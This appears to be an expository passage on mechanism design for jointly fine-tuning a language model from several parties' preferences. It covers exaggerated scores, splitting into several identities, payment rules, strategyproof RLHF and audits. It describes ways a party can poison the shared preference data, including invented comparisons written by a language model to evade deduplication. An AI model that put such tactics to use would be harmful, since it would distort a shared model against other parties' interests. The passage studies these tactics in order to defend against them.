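An engineer might limit reported gaps to 3 to keep the average stable. Only A, the heaviest party, could then override the other four by exaggerating, even though the same limit applies to everyone. In general, with a limit of b, a party can do this if its weight is greater than 1/(1 + b). If all the parties exaggerate up to the limit, the average becomes weighted majority rule and no longer reflects how strongly they feel.

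The server can standardise each party's scores to the same spread. A party then cannot exaggerate on every subject, but it can flatten its scores on subjects it doesn't care about and stretch them on those it does.

Comparisons leave less room for exaggeration, since each one records only which option was chosen and not how strongly it was preferred. But a divided party can leave out its minority's choices and be counted as if all its members agreed.

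*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses how groups, such as hospitals in one city or departments of one company, might misreport when they train a model jointly. Each group reports its size and a reward model. The provider trains the policy to maximise the sum of the groups' average scores, weighted by reported size, minus a penalty for departing from the starting model. Scores cannot be negative, and each group's scores must either add up to 1 or have a maximum of 1, so a group cannot multiply them all by ten.

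Without payments, honesty is rarely the best strategy. If a group prefers some responses to others but gives its least favorite a positive score, it can always do better by lowering that score, whatever the other groups report. The policy then gives that response less often. If the lowest score is already zero, the group can usually gain by changing another score. Sun and colleagues prove this under smoothness conditions on the penalty, and argue that the exceptions are unlikely. Honesty is always optimal for a group that likes every response equally, but such a group has no stake in the outcome.

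### Charging parties for their influence

Payments can make honesty the best strategy. Under the rule Sun and colleagues propose, each group pays for the loss its participation causes everyone else. The provider calculates this loss by leaving the group's own benefit out of the training objective, then subtracting the objective's current value from the value it would have had if the group had stayed away.

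If each party's benefit from getting its way equals its share of the data in percentage points, the considerations response wins the medicine question by 52 to 48 when there is no penalty. Without A, the doctor response would win and the other parties would have a total benefit of 48. With A, they get only 4, so A pays the difference of 44 for a benefit of 48. No other party pays, because no other party's absence would raise the total benefit of the rest.

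If B exaggerates its benefit from 24 to 30, the doctor response wins by 54 to 52. The others would have had 52 without B and now have 24, so B pays the difference, 28. B values the response at only 24, so lying leaves it 4 worse off.

Sun and colleagues prove that under this rule a group does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report, and that no honest group makes a loss. For the common penalties, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence, any other payment rule that guarantees honesty can differ from this one only by an amount that does not depend on the group's own report. If the server misreads each score by at most ε, a group of size w can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its scores.

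The team tested the rule with Llama-2 7B and two groups, one wanting harmless answers and the other humorous ones. In a second test, the groups wanted different qualities in summaries of Reddit posts. A group could overstate its size or distort its scores to play down what the other group wanted. Both lies gave the group a model it preferred, but once it had to pay, honesty gave it the best result in every case. To save computation, the team chose among blends of two separately trained models instead of training a new one for each report.

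The full rule needs an extra training run for each party to find out what would have happened without that party. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The provider can use models saved during the main run, which needs no extra training but no longer strictly guarantees honesty. Or it can stop the extra runs early, which keeps the guarantee but can make some payments negative.

Payments also require that the parties can express their benefits in money and afford to pay. A public hospital may have no budget for influence over a model, however much its patients have at stake. The money must also leave the project, because a party that expected a share of the others' payments would have a reason to increase those payments.

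Splitting can also defeat the payment rule. If A registers as twelve parties with 40,000 comparisons each, removing any one of them leaves a 48–48 tie. Because none of the twelve alone changes the others' total benefit, A gets the outcome it wants without paying anything.

### Making lies useless without payments

A training method is strategyproof if no party can gain by misreporting its preferences. Weighted majority rule between two fixed responses is strategyproof, because a party that votes against its favourite can only help the other response. With three or more responses, a method must sacrifice a lot to be strategyproof.

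*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of a profitable lie. In concrete terms, suppose one party values only brevity and another values only warmth. There are two possible responses. The first scores ½ on both qualities, and the second scores ¾ for brevity and 0 for warmth. The first has the higher total benefit, 1 against ¾. But if the party that values brevity pretends to dislike warmth as much as it likes brevity, the second wins by ¾ to ½. That party's real benefit rises from ½ to ¾, and the other's falls from ½ to 0. A similar lie works against the MaxMin rule, which favours the party with the lowest score.

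A party can do much more damage by claiming to care intensely about a quality that matters to nobody, to win support for a response that happens to have it. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct cases in which one such party makes the policy almost worthless to the group as a whole.

They also prove that with k parties, any strategyproof method can deliver as little as 1/k of the best achievable average benefit. The proof uses a 1970s theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite that a strategyproof voting rule without randomness must either have a dictator or choose from only two fixed options. A dictator may want something that is useless to everyone else, and the two fixed options may both be bad. Randomised rules can only mix these two types, so the limit applies to them too.

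To avoid such a large loss, Kleine Buening and colleagues accept a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It fits a separate reward model for each party and takes the median of each parameter. To allow for uncertainty, it then chooses the policy whose worst plausible result is best. Overstating a preference usually doesn't move the median, and the most a party can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of comparisons.

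The guarantee requires that the policy can adjust each quality of its responses independently of the others. In the example, briefer responses are less warm, so the guarantee does not apply. Part of the possible loss in quality depends on the number of parties, so five parties cannot remove it by collecting more comparisons. And because the median counts every party equally, a party can again benefit from registering several times.

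### Checking names and records

Per-party weights, capped weights, payments and unweighted medians all require the project to know who is behind each name. For five known institutions, this mostly means checking ownership. The parties still need a rule for borderline cases, such as two hospitals with the same owner but separate medical staff. Checks on individual annotators are less common. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* warns that most research platforms do little to verify that respondents are human.

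An auditor who can recognise a fake needs only a small sample of the comparisons themselves. If A adds 40,000 invented comparisons, they make up 7.7 percent of its data, and a random sample of 50 records will include at least one of them 98 percent of the time. The auditor then has to find the annotator and confirm the judgement, which is possible only if the party has kept the records. In federated training, the party may not be allowed to show its records to an outsider.

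Statistical checks can help detect unreliable annotators when nobody knows the right answers. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) tests one such check on real datasets, including one of preference comparisons, using a simulated mix of good and bad workers. Such a check can expose careless or automated work, but it cannot show whether a carefully made comparison reflects what the party wants.

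Deduplication finds little beyond exact copies, so a party can evade it by having a language model write a new prompt and two new responses for every invented comparison. It also requires the server to see the records and know where each one came from. Shi and colleagues suggest testing each client's update on clean data instead, but a project whose parties disagree about values has no neutral test set.

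Audits can discourage honest parties as well as dishonest ones. Zumer and colleagues study bankruptcy claims when supporting a claim has a cost and false claims cost at least as much as true ones. A rule makes honesty the best strategy exactly when a true claim never costs more to prove than it gains and a false one always costs at least as much as it gains. Under both proportional division and constrained equal awards, this requires that true claims cost nothing to prove and false ones cost at least their full value. For five claimants, a rule adapted from the Talmud still makes honesty the best strategy if true claims cost up to 20 percent of their value and false ones at least 80 percent.

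A joint project cannot simply copy these rates, because influence is not money. But the reasoning still applies: if E had to pay for its own audit, it might report fewer comparisons than it has. The project should therefore pay for audits itself and penalise only the parties whose records are false. The project has five known members, and their ownership will probably be easier to check than a million comparisons, which is a practical argument for caps or per-party weights. In a project open to any user group on the internet, new names are very easy to create, but data-proportional weights at least give nobody a reason to create them.
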